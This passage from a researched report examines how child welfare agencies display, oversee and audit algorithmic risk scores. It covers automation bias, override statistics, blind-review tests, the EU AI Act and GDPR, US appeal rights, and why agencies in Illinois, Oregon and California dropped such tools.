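A rank from 1 to 20 is easy to discuss, but it can mislead. In Larimer, a child with a score of 15 had a 14% chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 20 had a 48% chance. Someone who took 15 out of 20 to mean 75% would be wrong. Showing the probability avoids this mistake, provided that the screen names the event. The wording "Of 100 children with this score, about 14 entered foster care within two years" is less likely than "14%" alone to be mistaken for the chance that the child is being abused now.

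Labels and colours act as thresholds even when nobody intends them to. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, each score was shown with a colour from green to red, but the agency had never specified how staff should respond to each colour. They compared reports just above and just below each of the four boundaries. Staff investigated more often where the display changed from orange to red, but less often where it changed from "very low" to "low", and the other two boundaries made no clear difference. The overall effect was modest, and the unexpected drop at the lowest boundary suggests that some of it may be chance. Allegheny's display has a different weakness, because a screener who sees only "low-risk protocol" cannot tell a score of 2 from a score of 12.

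Explaining a score may not help a worker judge whether it is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which easy-to-follow explanations made a system seem more accurate, and one in which explanations helped people understand how a system worked but not whether a particular output was right. A list of reasons such as "frequent emergency visits" may therefore make a wrong score more persuasive. Workers would probably benefit more from seeing which records the model found, how recent they are and which ones it could not find, because they can check those.

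The screen should also show what information the score leaves out. Before the Larimer trial, workers practised on two kinds of case. One was a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, who gets a low score although the law requires an investigation. The other was the reverse, a child with a long history and a new allegation that does not legally count as maltreatment. The line "This score does not include today's allegation" would remind workers of both. It would have to be prominent, because Larimer's screen showed the probability of removal in the bottom corner and the teams seem to have discussed only the rank.

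## Checking that human review works

Even with a clear screen and a sensible default, the person reading a score may not notice when it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments mostly assume they will. He collected 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasised the professional's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. None required an agency to show beforehand that its staff could catch the algorithm's errors.

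### The case against oversight rules

Green thinks people are bad at reviewing algorithms' predictions, and cites research on both automation bias (trusting algorithms too much) and algorithm aversion (trusting them too little). Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The task is also awkward because an agency adopts an algorithm that is supposed to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's bad predictions.

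He also objects that a promise of human review protects the people in charge. It reassures the public about a tool that may not deserve their trust, and it lets managers blame a frontline worker when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the department disciplined the detective, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

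The claim that people are bad reviewers is weaker for child protection than for policing. Green mentions only briefly De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that Allegheny's staff overrode many wrong scores. The Larimer trial, published after Green's paper, comes close to the evidence he asks for. But workers in both counties could open a family's original records, and Allegheny's workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. An agency that gives its staff less time or less information can't assume it will get the same results.

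Discretion also does not always make decisions fairer. In the 2023 working paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the racial gap in Allegheny's investigations shrank most in the top tenth of scores, where the default left workers the least discretion. The gap there fell by 8.8 percentage points, or 83%, apparently because staff investigated more high-scoring white children.

Green's point about responsibility holds even where the reviewers are good. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Allegheny's tool had flagged 32.5% of reported Black children and 20.8% of white children for a "mandatory" investigation. When the Associated Press asked about this, the county replied that workers can always override the tool. They can, and they did reduce the disparity, but that doesn't explain why the tool should produce such a gap. Tools can also be blamed for staff's decisions, as in Mie,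 where the press blamed an AI system for a decision that staff had made without it.

Green would keep human review, but he wants each agency to justify its tool in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and to get approval from an elected body or the public before using it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology. Green would allow algorithms in decisions that call for a lot of discretion only if rigorous research shows that they improve people's decisions. He suggests testing this in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. Such tests are cheap, but they leave out much of what helps or hinders a hotline worker, such as nearby colleagues and a queue of calls. The agency therefore has to keep checking after the launch, as Green also recommends.

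### What to record

A useful log has more in it than the score and the decision.

| What to record | What it allows the agency to check |
|---|---|
| The score exactly as shown, the model version and a copy of the input data | Whether the software calculated the score correctly |
| The worker's view before seeing the score | Whether the score changed it |
| The final decision, who made it and how busy the office was | Whether staff closed reports because of workload |
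| The main fact behind the decision and its source | Whether the model already had that fact |
| Later reports, findings, removals and hospital injuries | Whether the decision was right |

The copy of the input data matters because databases change, which complicated the recalculation of Allegheny's faulty scores.

Workers' reasons for disagreeing with a score need to be specific. Eiermann and colleagues found that workers in Douglas County explained away scores they disagreed with by saying that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. This is true of almost every case, so a manager would learn nothing from a tick-box for "missing context". A manager can check a reason such as "The father has been in jail since March, according to the booking record", and if the same kind of fact keeps coming up, the developers can consider adding it to the model.

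Veale recommends that any county that uses scores to target services also measure how much extra data it collects on the families it selects.

### Why an override rate says little

The Carnegie Mellon research found that Allegheny's workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time. Kath Xu, a lawyer at the ACLU, asked whether a tool that had cost over a million dollars was worth it if screeners disagreed with it. The county presents overrides as proof that people remain in charge. The disagreement rate alone doesn't support either view.

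Two offices each handle 1,000 reports, 100 of them about abused children. The model marks 200 reports for investigation, including 60 of the 100. Staff in each office override it 100 times, closing 60 marked reports and investigating 40 unmarked ones.

| | No overrides | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused children among the 60 marked reports closed | – | 3 | 18 |
| Abused children among the 40 unmarked reports investigated | – | 16 | 2 |
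| Abused children investigated | 60 | 73 | 44 |
| Needless investigations | 140 | 107 | 136 |

Both offices override the model on 10% of reports and carry out 180 investigations. With its overrides, Office A finds 13 more abused children than the model alone would and spares 33 families a visit. Office B misses 16 more abused children than the model alone would. Its staff would have done as well by choosing which reports to override at random, since 30% of the marked reports and 5% of the unmarked ones concern abused children.

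Overrides in each direction need separate totals because they involve different mistakes and produce different feedback. An agency learns within weeks if a worker investigates an unmarked family without cause, but it may take years to learn that a worker closed a marked report about an abused child, or it may never find out. Staff who hear only about their needless visits will probably become more willing to close reports. To correct for this, the agency can check hospital records for the children in closed reports and have a second team reopen a random sample of the closed reports that the model had marked.

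Separate totals for each group of families can also reveal a problem that the overall figures hide. Suppose half of Office A's reports concern one ethnic group and half concern another.

| Office A | Group 1 (500 reports) | Group 2 (500 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked reports closed | 45, including 2 abused children | 15, including 1 abused child |
| Unmarked reports investigated | 5, including 4 abused children | 35, including 12 abused children |
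| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

Staff override the model at the same rate in both groups, but mostly to spare families in group 1 and to investigate families in group 2. When they investigated a family the model had not marked, they were right in 4 of 5 cases in group 1 and 12 of 35 in group 2. They may require stronger evidence before visiting a family in group 1.

Five cases are too few to support that conclusion. Even with more cases, the success rates could differ when staff apply the same standard to everyone, because one group might have more clear-cut cases. A manager should therefore read the 35 files and the recorded reasons before accusing anyone of bias. Bias is still a real risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges responded differently to the same risk information depending on the defendant's race, and the racial gap widened.

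### Tests for blind agreement

A log can't show whether a worker who agreed with the score thought about the case first. One way to check is to give a sample of files to a second reviewer who does not see the score. The reviewer needs the caller's account and the family's records as they stood when the first worker decided, with every mention of the score removed.

Suppose the first workers' decisions matched the score in 90% of 200 cases, and the blind reviewers' decisions matched it in 70%. The difference of 20 percentage points, give or take about eight, estimates how much the score influenced the workers' decisions. To judge whether they were wrong to be influenced, the agency has to look at what happened to the children in the roughly 40 cases where the score seems to have changed the decision.

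Another test uses closed cases in training sessions. Workers review old files with false scores attached, some too high and some too low, and the trainer counts how many they correct. Allegheny's software fault was an accidental version of this test. Doing it deliberately on live cases would put children and families at risk, which using closed cases avoids. The trainer should again report results separately for scores that were too high and too low.

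Agencies with a default can also compare families just above and just below its threshold. These families are almost equally risky, so a jump in investigations at the threshold must come mostly from the default. If staff investigate 45% of children just below the threshold and 70% just above it, the default causes about 25 extra investigations per 100 children. If they investigate nearly 100% above it, human review has almost stopped there.

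The agency can then calculate how many extra investigations prevent one injury. Suppose 5% of the children just below the threshold are injured in the following year, compared with 4% of those just above it. For every 1,000 children, the default causes 250 more investigations and prevents ten injuries, or one injury for every 25 investigations. A study on Allegheny's scale can detect an effect of this size, but a small county would need many years of data.

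The comparison works only if staff can't move a family's score across the threshold. If workers reran the tool with a relative left out to avoid the default, an unusual number of families would score just below the threshold, and the two groups would no longer be alike. The analyst should check for this cluster of scores before looking at any outcomes.

### European law in December 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, AI systems that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim are high-risk. VioGén serves that purpose, but a system with fixed rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act. The category is limited to law enforcement authorities and bodies working for them, so a child protection hotline's model would probably fall outside it. Such a model might come under a separate category for public benefits and services, but it is unclear whether a compulsory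 investigation counts as a "service".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Other articles require automatic logs and notice to people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, with separate notice rules for police. The Act does not require proof that reviewers catch errors, an omission Green also criticised in the 2021 draft.

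None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days earlier. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The current dates are as follows:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as assessing the risk to crime victims | 2 December 2027 |
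| High-risk because it is part of a product under EU safety law, possibly including some hospital software | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before its date and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by December 2027 generally has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A police force with an old tool could therefore have until 2030, unless the tool has a major redesign after December 2027. A force that buys a new tool in 2028 will have to comply at once.

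Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A worker's signature at the end may not be enough to take a decision outside this rule.

The EU Court of Justice made that harder to argue in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated loan applicants' scores and sent the scores to banks, which formally made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

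By the same reasoning, a risk score could count as the decision in an agency whose staff nearly always follow it. The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. The case also involved two separate organisations, SCHUFA and the bank, whereas many agencies run their own models. Police come under a different directive with a similar rule. An agency is in a much better position to show that its staff make the decisions if it has records of blind reviews and well-founded overrides, and not only signatures.

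European and British guidance that Green reviewed also warns that a decision may count as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. It would be a mistake if managers responded by setting a quota for disagreement, because Office B overrides the model as often as Office A does.

### Notice and appeal in the United States

American families can challenge the decisions that follow from a risk score more easily than the score itself. States that take federal grants under the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act must have caseworkers tell parents about the allegations at first contact, and must offer an appeal against an official finding of abuse or neglect. A court must review a child's removal. But no federal law appears to give parents a general right to know that a model scored them or to contest the score. If a wrong score leads to an investigation that finds nothing, the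 parents have no finding to appeal.

Erin Dalton, then the head of Allegheny's human services department, played down the problem to the Associated Press, pointing out that court cases have a judge and lawyers on both sides. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, disagreed, arguing that a family's contact with the hotline and an investigator already raises the chance of removal. Chor's argument is stronger for investigations, because most never reach a judge.

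The most relevant court rulings come from criminal law. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion and received written warnings about the tool's weaknesses. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any decision has no use. The ruling does not bind child protection agencies, but they defend their tools in much the same way.

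Civil rights law provides another way to check. The Markup notes that the Justice Department was examining Allegheny's tool for possible civil rights violations in 2023, but the outcome is unclear. In New York State, a bill called the Digital Fairness Act would require agencies to carry out a civil rights audit before using an automated decision tool, tell people when it was used on them and let them contest the decision. A lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services told The Markup that the case files parents' lawyers now receive contain no hint that New York City used a model.

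Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* states that using algorithms in such sensitive work "mandates high transparency", but the county does not show parents the scores. After closing an investigation, an agency could write to the family, say that a model had played a part and list the records it used. Parents could then show, for example, that a jail booking belonged to somebody else, whereas they could hardly dispute a probability of 14%. The agency would correct the record, recalculate the score and note the error in its log. Reports closed without a visit would need a different rule, because a letter might alert an abuser and put a child in danger.

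### Why agencies dropped their models

By 2022, child welfare agencies in at least 26 states had considered algorithmic tools and at least 11 had deployed them, according to ACLU figures that the Associated Press reported. Some agencies later stopped using the tools, but seldom because they had carefully tested how staff used the scores.

Illinois stopped using Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback in December 2017. The head of its child welfare department told the Chicago Tribune that the software did not seem to be predicting much. It had rated more than 4,100 children as having a 90% or higher chance of death or serious injury within two years, which overwhelmed caseworkers with alerts. Yet it had given little or no warning about several children whose deaths made the news. If the probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of the 4,100 would have died or been seriously hurt. Comparing the predictions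 with past cases would have exposed the fault before any caseworker saw an alert. The state may have lost little by stopping, since the later evaluation of the same process elsewhere found no reduction in severe repeat maltreatment.

In 2018, Oregon introduced a hotline tool inspired by Allegheny's, but stopped using it in mid-2022. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the decision to concerns that the tool could disproportionately affect Black families. Oregon announced the decision within weeks of the Associated Press report on Allegheny. Its hotline switched to Structured Decision Making forms, which officials expected to be fairer. No published study seems to have compared racial gaps or harm to children before and after the change, so it is unclear whether the tool had been increasing bias or limiting it.

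California reached a similar decision after a three-year pilot. A state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias, according to The Markup. Los Angeles County, which began a pilot in 2021, reported no increase in racial bias and decided in 2024 to keep its system. Both results may be right because the tools and their uses differed, but the favourable result comes from the agency that wanted to use the tool.

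By contrast, New York City's Administration for Children's Services has expanded from two predictive models in 2018 to six, according to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a critical article from August 2026. One forecasts how busy each area's caseworkers will be. Another predicts which families are likely to become homeless, so that the agency can decide who gets its 100 housing vouchers. The agency argues that the models do not need public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. Green warns against using human review in this way. A model used to choose which investigations get a second look affects those families, whoever makes the final decision.

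The city council tried to change this in November 2025, when it unanimously passed bills to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office would analyse the tools agencies use, take public comments and order corrections (New York City Council, 2025). It would also assess new tools before agencies deploy them and set up a way for people to complain (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 199*, 2024). This is close to Green's proposal, except that no elected body would vote on each tool. The package was at least the third such attempt in six years, according to City & State New York (2025). It is unclear whether the office has started work, and Defector still found very little public oversight nine months later.

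Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed a children's services commissioner who grew up partly in foster care and favours preventive help over removals. Dalton, who oversaw Allegheny's tool, now runs the city's social services, which administer public benefits. Neither appointment has led to a reported change in the models.

The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which funds state child welfare programmes, is encouraging more agencies to adopt such tools. It promoted them in March 2026 in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) and has since awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for pilots. If all ten record scores, overrides and outcomes in the same format, researchers could compare offices that use defaults with offices that do not, which is hard to do with existing studies.
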